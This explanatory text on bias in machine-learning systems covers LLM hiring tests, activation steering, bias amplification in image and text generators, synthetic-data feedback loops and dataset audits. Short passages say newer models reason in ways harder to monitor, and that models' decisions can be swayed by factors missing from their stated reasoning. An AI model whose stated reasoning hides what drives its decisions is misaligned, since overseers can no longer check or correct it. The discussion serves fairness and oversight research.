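Newer models do much better on the simple test, at least if the concern is prejudice against black applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models did so to a statistically significant degree. Nine favoured black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap.

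These averages conceal many individual reversals, because decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out.

| Model | Gap in callback rates | Pairs in which only one applicant got a callback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points for white-sounding names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 points for black-sounding names | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points for black-sounding names | 2.3% |

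Changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in about 3,640 pairs. Roughly 2,180 of these changes favoured the black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one. Some of them may not be due to race, since swapping one white-sounding name for another might also change some decisions.

Llama-3.1-8B also shows how much the result depends on the test. It had the strongest preference for black-sounding names in Gao and colleagues' study, but it gave worse ratings to tweets in African American English in Kondapally and colleagues' study. The tasks differed, but an employer who tested only names would have had no warning about the worse ratings for dialect.

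It is less clear whether the models of 2026 would pass the harder tests. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the employer but left out some of the details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests, including a description of the employer's culture and a demand for a top-10% candidate. The dialect studies published in 2026 tested models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.4-mini's result is therefore good evidence only about names in plain prompts.

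*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method that tests many possible influences on a model's decisions about jobs, loans and university places. It keeps those that have a statistically significant effect but that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Testers therefore rely less on guessing the right bias in advance.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about black and white people and took the difference, which gives a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. Then they moved every new activation to the midpoint along each direction:

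new activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Changing the activations this way reduced the gaps in hiring decisions to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It also worked for the college affiliations, even though the directions came from an unrelated dataset. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the colleges. Performance fell only slightly for most models, but one lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

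This method needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. It also requires someone to suspect race or gender first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One copy of a language model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The descriptions can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward a faithful description, so researchers have to use other means to confirm what the descriptions suggest. As with race in X-rays, a model that has inferred a trait may not have used it.

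No one can yet fully explain how a large model works, and the main research teams now focus less on trying to. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, reading a hiring model's justifications will be an even weaker check than it was in 2025.

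Cammarata argues more optimistically in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what most neurons respond to won't automatically show whether a particular rejection depended on race, because that dependence may involve many neurons at once.

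### Whether algorithms are easier to question than people

Human decisions are also opaque, and defenders of algorithms argue that a model, however complex, is easier to investigate than a manager. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a contribution to this debate, warns against treating algorithms as objective and traces their problems to the people who choose the outcome to predict, the features and the training sample. Those choices can leave records that an investigator can inspect, whereas a manager may not know why they preferred one applicant.

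The hiring experiments support this argument. Gao and colleagues modelled their study on a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white-sounding names. Using a language model, Gao and colleagues could test the same application under different names, with no memory of the earlier version, and identify every pair in which the decision changed. The field experiment could not do this because recruiters cannot forget an application on request.

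But an investigator needs access to the model, which rejected applicants rarely have. The investigator also has to use the right prompts. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with one prompt and a large gap with another, so an employer could run thousands of tests that find no bias but don't resemble its own hiring process. The argument is strongest when an independent investigator can test the model with the prompts and settings that the employer actually uses.

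### Whether a simple model would do

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her examples is a model with three rules, which predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it by hand. Rudin also argues that when many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

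How often an interpretable model can replace a complex one without losing accuracy depends on the data. Fuster and colleagues' random forest predicted mortgage default better than logistic regression, and Blattner and colleagues' simple regression lost considerable accuracy. But a regression on a few variables may be much less accurate than the best interpretable model a skilled developer could build, so these results aren't decisive. Images and free text are harder cases because they don't come with a short list of meaningful features. Yet the admissions rubric that Isley and colleagues tested turned essays and letters into such a list. When the labels were biased, the rubric matched the officers' original scores better than the opaque alternative did.

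*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) argues, by contrast, that simple rules can be unfair. The rule about more than three prior offences, for example, treats four offences from twenty years ago like four from last year. If one group's offences are older on average, perhaps because police used to target it, the rule overstates that group's risk. A more complex model could account for the dates.

People also can't tell from a readable formula whether its label is flawed. Anyone reading Rudin's rules can see that they count young men as high risk, but can't tell from the rules whether arrest records are a fair measure of offending. The healthcare algorithm's flaw was in its label, so a three-variable scorecard that predicted cost would probably have had the same flaw.

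As a rough guide, Blattner and colleagues' theory supports requiring a simple model when it would be nearly as accurate as a complex one, or when the developer's aims differ so much from the regulator's that no short summary of a complex model could constrain the developer.

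## Language and image models trained on web data and on synthetic data

A three-rule scorecard can't replace a model that writes essays or draws portraits. Developers train these generative models on huge collections of text and pictures from the web. The labels come from the material itself rather than from a separate column of recorded outcomes. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and an image model learns to produce the picture that goes with a caption.

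A disparity can grow or shrink at every stage between the world and the model's output. Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The engineer picked up" with "her" or "his". The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Share of "her" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 30 of every 100 engineers are women | 30% |
| Writing and posting | Each male engineer appears in texts 1.5 times as often as each female one | 22% |
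| Collecting and filtering | Developers keep 80% of the texts about men and 72% of those about women | 20% |
| Training | The model learns the frequencies in its data | 20% |
| Preference ratings | Raters' choices raise the odds of "his" by a fifth | 18% |
| Sampling | A setting that favours likely words picks the next word | 10% |

No single stage looks alarming, but together they take the share from 30% women among engineers to 10% "her" in the model's output. Half of that drop happened before training began, so anyone who compares the output only with the workforce will wrongly blame the model for all of it.

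### What people photograph, write and post

Age is useful for studying the first stages because it has a true value. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared the ages of men and women in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Their largest source was Google Images, where they searched for 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "banker" and had people judge the age and sex of the faces. The women looked younger than the men on average.

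The same pattern appeared in celebrities' real ages. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, but only 3.3 years younger in pictures from the same celebrities' Wikipedia pages. Developers can therefore roughly halve a disparity by collecting images from a different website.

American census figures show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce. In production and service jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google Images showed the men as older. The comparison is possible only for whole industries, because the census has no figures that combine age and sex for each occupation. The pictures of celebrities may accurately reflect whom the film industry hires, which would make their age gap historical bias. The pictures of ordinary workers misrepresent the workforce, which is a data flaw.

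Text has a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models gave similar results. Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap in pictures tends to be wider for occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations are only about 0.1.

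The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model, to write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names chosen to suggest similar ages and backgrounds. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience. When the model scored the CVs from 1 to 100, older applicants did better, but each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or about 1.2 points over thirty years. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

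Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification. They compared GPT-4o mini's output with the census and with CVs written without a name, not with the model's training text, which OpenAI has not published. The results show that the output differs from the workforce, but not how much of that difference was already in the training data.

### What captions leave out

Researchers can compare the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with its training pictures because these come from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, and measured amplification as Zhao and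 colleagues did, by the increase in the majority sex's share. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so men's share rose from 75% to 90%, an amplification of 15 points. The average for all occupations was 12.6 points.

Most of this came from the way people write captions, because they tend to mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned sex, but only 10% of the rest. The researchers' prompts never mentioned sex, so the model reproduced the 10% it had accurately learned from captions that didn't mention it either.

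Seshadri and colleagues recalculated the average with training captions that were more like the prompts:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.7 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.4 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears, and almost none remains when the training captions themselves are used as prompts. However, the analysis leaves out occupations in which the majority sex changed between the training and generated pictures. It also uses the CLIP model to classify people's sex, and Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to process prompts, so the two could share errors.

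Whatever the cause, a user who asks for an image of an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the network exaggerated its data, developers would need to change how it learns. If captions mention an engineer's sex only when it is unusual, developers could add the missing descriptions or change the prompts.

Filtering can also change a disparity before training starts. A filter that removes offensive text or ugly pictures is a classifier with a cut-off, so it can reject one group's material more often than another's. Evidence on this stage is limited. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for longer than version 1.4 on a subset of LAION filtered for higher quality, and its average amplification was slightly lower, at 12.1 points. This suggests the extra training on filtered pictures did little harm, but it doesn't show whether the filter removed some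 groups' pictures more often than others'.

### What raters reward

After the first round of training, developers usually show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard mathematical description,

new odds of answer A over B = old odds × e^((reward for A − reward for B) / β)

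where the rewards summarise the raters' preferences and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a difference in reward of only 0.018 raises the odds by a fifth, as in the example of the engineer. A slight preference that most raters share, perhaps without noticing it, can therefore have a visible effect.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that preference training teaches models to give the unbiased answer when asked directly, while the biased association still influences their decisions. Its main example is covert prejudice against African American English. This is evidence that preference training can leave a bias in place, but not that it creates or enlarges one. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need copies of a model from before and after each stage of training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues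 ask companies to provide these copies, and note that outside researchers studying bias seldom get them.

### How sampling settings change a disparity

A trained language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate procedure picks one. The procedure's most familiar setting is the temperature, T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the example, a temperature of 0.7 reduces "her" from 18% to 10%. If the procedure always picks the most likely word, "her" never appears, just as the hiring cut-off rejected every southerner.

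Image generators have settings of their own. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. At each step, the network estimates what to remove, once with the prompt and once without it. A setting called guidance exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

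Guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better, but it also favours whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from pictures in general. Suppose women are 25% of the people in pictures of engineers and 50% of the people in all pictures. An idealised calculation multiplies each sex's share among engineers by (share among engineers / share among all pictures)^w, where w is the strength of the guidance, and rescales the results to total 100%. With w = 1, the weights are 0.25 × 0.5 for women and 0.75 × 1.5 for men, so women fall to 10%. With w = 3, they fall to about 1%. The pictures that models generate follow this formula only loosely.

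In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested such settings without changing the trained models. Some of their models learned from data with a known bias, such as digits that usually appeared on a particular background colour, or faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The generated pictures followed the biased pattern less often than the training data did when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong.

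The number of steps also affected the bias. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so using fewer steps could reduce the bias with little loss of quality, though it would not remove it. They did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training pictures, so the result does not show whether the model amplified the bias in its data.

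The researchers had expected that adding random noise during image generation would produce more unusual pictures. Instead it increased the bias, but only when they added it in the middle of the process. They suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to a typical image, so a random jump to another path will usually land on one that does. They did not test this explanation directly, but the finding still means that any single figure for a diffusion model's bias amplification is incomplete without the sampling settings.

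### The dispute over mirrors and amplifiers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models typically exaggerate the biases of both their training data and the people who produced it. They reject the claim, which companies often make in response to evidence of bias, that a model only mirrors its data. If models do exaggerate bias, cleaner data won't be enough to fix the problem.

They cite five studies for this claim, and the baselines are important:

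- Hofmann and colleagues' research on dialect found stereotypes more negative than those people now express openly.
- Work by Lehr and colleagues on cognitive dissonance, the tendency to adjust one's attitudes to fit one's behaviour, compares GPT-4o with human results.
- Cheung, Maier and Lieder's study of moral decisions also compares language models with people.
- A study by Lehr, Lothe and Banaji of character judgments based on faces is likewise framed as a comparison with humans.
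- Bianchi and colleagues' study of image generators compares pictures with real-world statistics, as Roos and colleagues point out.

None of these baselines is the training data. The commentary itself acknowledges that nearly all the research it describes was done without access to that data. The studies may show that models are more biased than people, but a model that copied its data perfectly would also look more biased than people if the data were. The online pictures of workers show that this can happen, because they contain an age gap that the workforce doesn't have. (Two of the commentary's three authors also worked on two of the five studies, and Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.)

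Their argument that models do more than mirror their data is better supported for biases that the data could not have contained. They cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which language models had to select candidates from invented groups. The models came to favour some groups, although the experiment controlled for the candidates' quality. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the way models explore their options. Similarly, a bank that never lends to a group never finds out that its members repay. The result shows that a model can develop biases that were not in its data, but not that it exaggerates the biases it copied.

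Evidence that models exaggerate patterns in their training data comes mainly from image models. Zhao and colleagues' image classifier did so, and Roos and colleagues cite a diffusion model that strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds found in its training pictures. For Stable Diffusion, a fair comparison reduced the measured amplification from 12.6 points to 4.4. Large language models may also amplify patterns in their data, but the five studies can't establish whether they do.

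Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models, but in Gao and colleagues' hiring tests, only the oldest model clearly favoured white-sounding names.

### When a model's output becomes training data

Amplification in one model becomes more serious if its output trains the next. The process has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on material that people made.
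2. People use the model and post some of its output online.
3. Developers collect a new dataset, which now contains both human and model-made material.
4. They train a new model on it, which treats the old model's mistakes as facts.

The cycle repeats from the second step. Here the model produces the records itself, whereas in the policing loop, forecasts determined which real events police recorded.

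Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate how labels produced by a model can amplify a disparity in a dataset. In their example, two thirds of the women in a set of photographs of female health workers are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always picks the likeliest label will call every one a nurse. Suppose the collection starts with 1,000 pictures and grows by 1,000 each round, with people labelling 200 of the new pictures and the model labelling 800. The share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 80% after one round and approaches 93% in the long run. A model that instead labels a random two thirds as nurses will get many individual pictures wrong, but the share will stay at 67%.

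Between these extremes, a simple calculation shows how far a bias can drift. Let h be the share of nurses in human labels, and D the share in the whole collection once it has settled down. Each round adds m human labels and k labels from a model whose predictions exceed the share in its training data by δ. For D to stay the same, the new labels must have the same share as the old ones:

D = (m × h + k × (D + δ)) / (m + k), which gives D = h + (k / m) × δ

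The model's predictions are δ higher than D, so

final drift in predictions = ((m + k) / m) × δ

With 200 human labels (m) and 800 model labels, the multiplier is 5, so an error (δ) of 2 points in a single round of training can lead to a drift of up to 10 points. Taori and Hashimoto prove that this expression is an upper limit for every round if people keep adding labels that the model hasn't influenced and the kinds of pictures they take stay the same. The model must also stay within the same δ of its training data, whatever mix of labels the data contains and however large the dataset grows. Without new human labels, m is zero and the expression gives no limit.

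Their experiments show both outcomes. In one, half the pictures in a collection showed dogs, and the model labelled 80% of the new pictures in each round. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. In another, the model identified the sex of people doing various activities. Women made up about 70% of the people in the activities the researchers tracked, but the first model already predicted 90%. With that 20-point error and a multiplier of 5, the formula allows a drift of 100 points, so it sets no effective limit. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time. In activities where men were the majority, it came to predict men more often.

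The dog classifier was stable even though it always picked the most likely label. Earlier research suggests this is because classifiers that fit their training data exactly tend to reproduce its mix of labels when they are uncertain. Memorisation, which hurt the worst-performing group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, can therefore help keep a feedback loop stable.

The sampling method had a similar effect on text. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new examples. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the likeliest sentence, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula allows. Training the model for five times as long, so that it memorised its data, kept the final number down to 0.8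 but made the model much worse at predicting new text. A feedback loop strengthens the model's errors, which aren't always harmful. Toxic language did not increase with either method, and it became less common when the model searched for the likeliest sentence.

### Repeated rounds without new human data

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied chains of image generators in which each generator learns only from its predecessor's pictures. They also trained a chain of classifiers on those pictures, each learning from the previous classifier's labels. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority sex eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. With FairFace, a collection balanced by race and sex, the pictures deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced, so worse pictures don't always mean that a group is lost. Wyllie and colleagues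 found it hard to predict which group would dominate.

Mixing in equal amounts of real data slowed the decline considerably. Selecting training examples to represent groups and labels more evenly also helped in most cases, but not with FairFace, where the first generator had already failed to produce enough faces of most races.

A developer could easily miss the decline, which appeared only when Wyllie and colleagues tested the classifiers against the original data. When they tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and the gap in error rates between groups was close to zero.

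In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. In some runs the model continued the opening of a real biography, so about half of each text was still human-written. In others it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. Some runs kept training the same model, while others restarted from an earlier version each round, so that only the synthetic text carried over between rounds.

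To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies from outside the training set and had it choose between the correct profession and a similar one. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then took the square root of the average squared difference. The model trained on the original biographies had a gap of 13.2 points by this measure and scored 42.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

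| Further training | Gap after one round | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Same model, real openings | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Same model, three examples | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted model, real openings | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted model, three examples | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

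The gap grew in every run that used synthetic text, but not in the run that used only human text. After one round, the gap had already risen by 3 to 4 points, while MMLU scores had fallen by less than 2. Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse", because the disparity worsens before scores on ordinary tests fall much. In the second row of the table, the model's accuracy for male nurses was 9 points lower than for female nurses at the start and 43 points lower at the end.

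The paper's other interpretations are weaker. It says the model kept getting better at predicting text, but it measured this on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing is easier for it to predict. MMLU scores also fell with human text alone, so synthetic text wasn't the only cause. Continuing with the same model wasn't always worse than restarting. In the run with three examples, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but by then the MMLU score was about what guessing would produce. A model that can no longer do the task may treat men and women more equally for that reason alone.

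The results for single professions are also unstable. Among physicians, the gap in the second row went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. The researchers give no margins of error, so the overall increase is more convincing than any ranking of the four methods. They also acknowledge that using larger models or filtering synthetic text might give different results.

These experiments leave out a steady supply of new human material, the main source of stability in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. People still write much of what appears online, so the real web should be more stable than a closed chain of models. But human material helps only if it is independent of the models, and there is some evidence that it may not be. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased AI system adopted its racial preferences almost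 exactly. Participants resisted only when the bias was extreme.

Search results can influence people too. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 459 Americans searched Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as apples, then estimated the average age of people in various jobs. Those who had picked a picture of a woman for an occupation guessed 1.75 years younger than the comparison group, and those who had picked a man guessed 0.64 years older. Participants chose their own pictures, so the sex of the person pictured wasn't randomly assigned. If search results do shift people's judgments, some of the bias in the next dataset will come from models and search engines, even in text written entirely by people.

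## Auditing a dataset of individual records

A developer can look for many of these problems before training a model. A data audit is a structured examination of a dataset for properties likely to produce unfair or wrong predictions. For a table with one row per person, an auditor can work through six steps:

1. Write down what the label records and what it is meant to stand for.
2. Compare each group's share of the rows with its share of the people the model will serve.
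3. Measure missing values and recording errors separately for each group.
4. Try to predict group membership from the features.
5. Compare the label with an outcome that past decisions have influenced less.
6. Train a basic model and report its errors by group.

An audit starts with what the label means, because every later result depends on it. An error rate of 10%, for example, is good only if the label is worth predicting.

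The company that hired 60% of P and 40% of Q is a useful test case, because we know what is wrong with its records. Half of each group could do the job well, but the company doesn't know that. As before, it has 1,000 past applicants from each group, with 90% of P in the north and 90% of Q in the south.

### Counting people and blanks

The auditor writes down that the label records the managers' decisions and is meant to stand for who would do the job well. This identifies what to check later, but doesn't prove the label is biased.

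Each group makes up half of the rows, so neither is underrepresented if each also makes up half of future applicants. Each group's share of the rows has to be compared with its share of the people the model will score. If the company were about to open an office where 80% of applicants came from Q, the same table would underrepresent Q.

The company's table has no blanks, so to illustrate the third step, suppose that exam results were missing for 5% of P and 25% of Q. Analysts often delete incomplete rows, which would leave 950 members of P and 750 of Q. Q's share would fall from 50% to 44%, so the auditor should repeat the headcount after any cleaning. Filling each blank with the average result would keep the rows but make a quarter of Q look average, whatever their real results.

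Counting blank fields misses some gaps, since a thin credit file can have every field filled in and still contain little information. To find wrong entries, which the count also misses, the auditor can draw 100 rows at random from each group and check them against the original documents. If 2 rows are wrong for group P and 12 for group Q, the model will have less reliable information about group Q.

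### Measuring how well the features reveal the group

The fourth step is to train a model to predict who belongs to P from the same features the hiring model will use. The usual measure of its success is the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of P higher than a randomly chosen member of the other group, counting a tie as half.

With postcode as the only feature, the best guess is that the northerner belongs to P. In 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), the member of P lives in the north and the member of Q in the south, so the guess is right. In 18% of pairs both people live in the same region, and these ties count as 9%. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. For any yes-or-no feature there is a shortcut:

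AUC = 0.5 + (share of one group with the feature − share of the other group with it) / 2

The blanks in the exam results would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.6, so whether a value is missing can itself be a weak proxy. In a larger table, the auditor should test all the features together with a flexible model, because weak proxies can add up and a weighted sum can miss combinations of features.

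An AUC of 0.9 shows that the postcode could carry a bias into the model. Whether it does depends on the label.

### Testing the label and the model

The audit has found a strong proxy and a label that may be biased. The table can't show whether the label is biased, because it would look the same if 60% of P and 40% of Q really could do the job. The auditor needs information from outside the table.

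Suppose the company gives a practical test to 200 randomly chosen applicants from each group, and the markers don't see their names. The sample has to include applicants the managers rejected, since the managers may have misjudged them. Half of each group passes. The margin of error on the difference in pass rates is about 10 percentage points, so a true gap of 20 points is very unlikely. With 50 people from each group, the margin would be about 20 points, and the test would prove little. Among the applicants who passed, the managers had hired 60% of those in P and 40% of those in Q. This result shows that the label is biased, which the earlier steps did not.

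The outside measure doesn't have to be perfect, but the managers' preferences must have affected it less than they affected the label. Counts of chronic illness served as the outside measure for the healthcare algorithm that predicted cost. A practical test can have its own bias, for example if members of one group can more easily afford coaching for it. Where no better measure exists, as with most criminal offending, the auditor can only report that nobody has verified the label.

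The last step is to train a basic model. The results below are for a model that uses only postcodes and hires everyone who scores above 0.5, which means everyone in the north.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for whom the model disagrees with the managers | 42% | 42% |
| Of those the managers hired, share the model rejects | 10% | 90% |
| Of those able to do the job, share the model rejects | 10% | 90% |

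The groups have the same overall error rate, so an auditor has to separate the kinds of error to see the large difference between them. But the second row would be the same if the managers had judged everyone correctly, so comparing the model's predictions with the managers' judgments can reveal a disparity in the model but not a fault in the judgments used as labels.

### Seven datasets with deliberate faults

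An audit may find several faults, and the developer must then decide which to fix first. Ceccon and colleagues added faults to the training data and left the test data unchanged to measure how much damage each fault does.

Five of their seven datasets are tables. Adult contains incomes from the 1994 US census, COMPAS covers reoffending, Crime covers violence in American communities, Folktables covers employment, and German covers credit risk. The other two contain medical images. NIH has chest X-rays, and Fitzpatrick17k has photographs of skin conditions. They analysed Adult twice, once by sex and once by marital status, which makes eight comparisons.

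Their main measure looks only at cases with the favourable outcome, such as people with high incomes, and asks what share of them the model identifies. If it identifies 70% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women, the gap is 10 points. (In the medical datasets, the "favourable" outcome is a diagnosis, because it leads to treatment.)

To create underrepresentation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they switched 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They measured proxy strength by AUC, as in the hiring audit. They used logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. The table shows gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

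| Dataset and group attribute | Proxy AUC | No added fault | Group removed entirely | 20% of labels switched | All labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
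| NIH, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 3 points, and removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two comparisons. Switching labels widened the gap far more. In the Adult dataset, switching a fifth of women's favourable labels had as much effect as removing every woman from the training data.

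Label bias did the most damage where the data contained strong proxies for group membership. The four comparisons with a proxy AUC above 0.9 also have the four widest gaps in the last column. A model that can identify a group's members from proxies can learn to give them unfavourable predictions without changing its predictions for everyone else. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time from Adult and Folktables, the switched labels had less effect on the gap.

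Biased labels can still do harm when proxies are weak. In COMPAS, switching all the labels left the gap almost unchanged but made the model much worse for both groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the share it correctly identified fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for black defendants. The model couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so it applied the false pattern to both. In a more extreme case, a support vector classifier, another common type of model, predicted that every defendant would reoffend, which made its gap zero. An auditor should therefore report each group's rates as well as the difference between them.

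Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data. Their results support this for datasets like these, where a rule learned from one group seems to work about as well for the other. The conclusion would be wrong for the hospital whose two groups of patients had different recovery times, because a model trained only on P would be off by ten days for the average member of Q. The effect of removing a group can also depend on the type of model. Removing all the women from Adult widened the gap from 10 to 30 points for a random forest and from 8 to 21 for logistic regression. But in Crime, removing the disadvantaged group narrowed the random forest's gap from 33 to 16.

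Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training may be better than including it. With a fifth of the labels switched, the gap was narrower without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. They warn against using their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion. They also advise developers who have little good data on a disadvantaged group to use it for testing before training.

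### Three measures for a data profile

Outside experiments, auditors seldom have a clean test set, so Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that auditors can compute from the dataset alone. They call these measures a Data Bias Profile.

The measure of underrepresentation is the advantaged group's share of the rows minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the hiring example it is zero. If the disadvantaged group made up 10% of both the data and the population, the measure would be 0.8 even though the group was not underrepresented. The auditor therefore has to compare the measure with the same difference in the population.

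The AUC for predicting the group from the other variables measures how well they act as proxies for it. In the hiring example, the AUC is 0.9. As in the COMPAS test, a low AUC doesn't rule out harm from a biased label.

Label bias is much harder to measure from the inside. Ceccon and colleagues train a model on the label and check how well its scores separate people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable ones:

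separation difference = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

- A is the chance that someone from the advantaged group with a favourable label outscores someone from the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable label.
- B is the same chance with the groups swapped.
- C is the model's AUC within the advantaged group.
- D is its AUC within the disadvantaged group.

For the hiring model that uses postcodes, A is 0.9, B is 0.1, and C and D are both 0.5, so the separation difference is 0.4. If the label had recorded ability, everyone would have scored 0.5 and the difference would have been zero. The measure is therefore sensitive to the managers' bias. But it would also be 0.4 if 60% of P and 40% of Q really were able to do the job, because it uses only the features, groups and labels. A high value is a good reason to look for an outside measure of the outcome, but it can't replace one. Ceccon and colleagues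 acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

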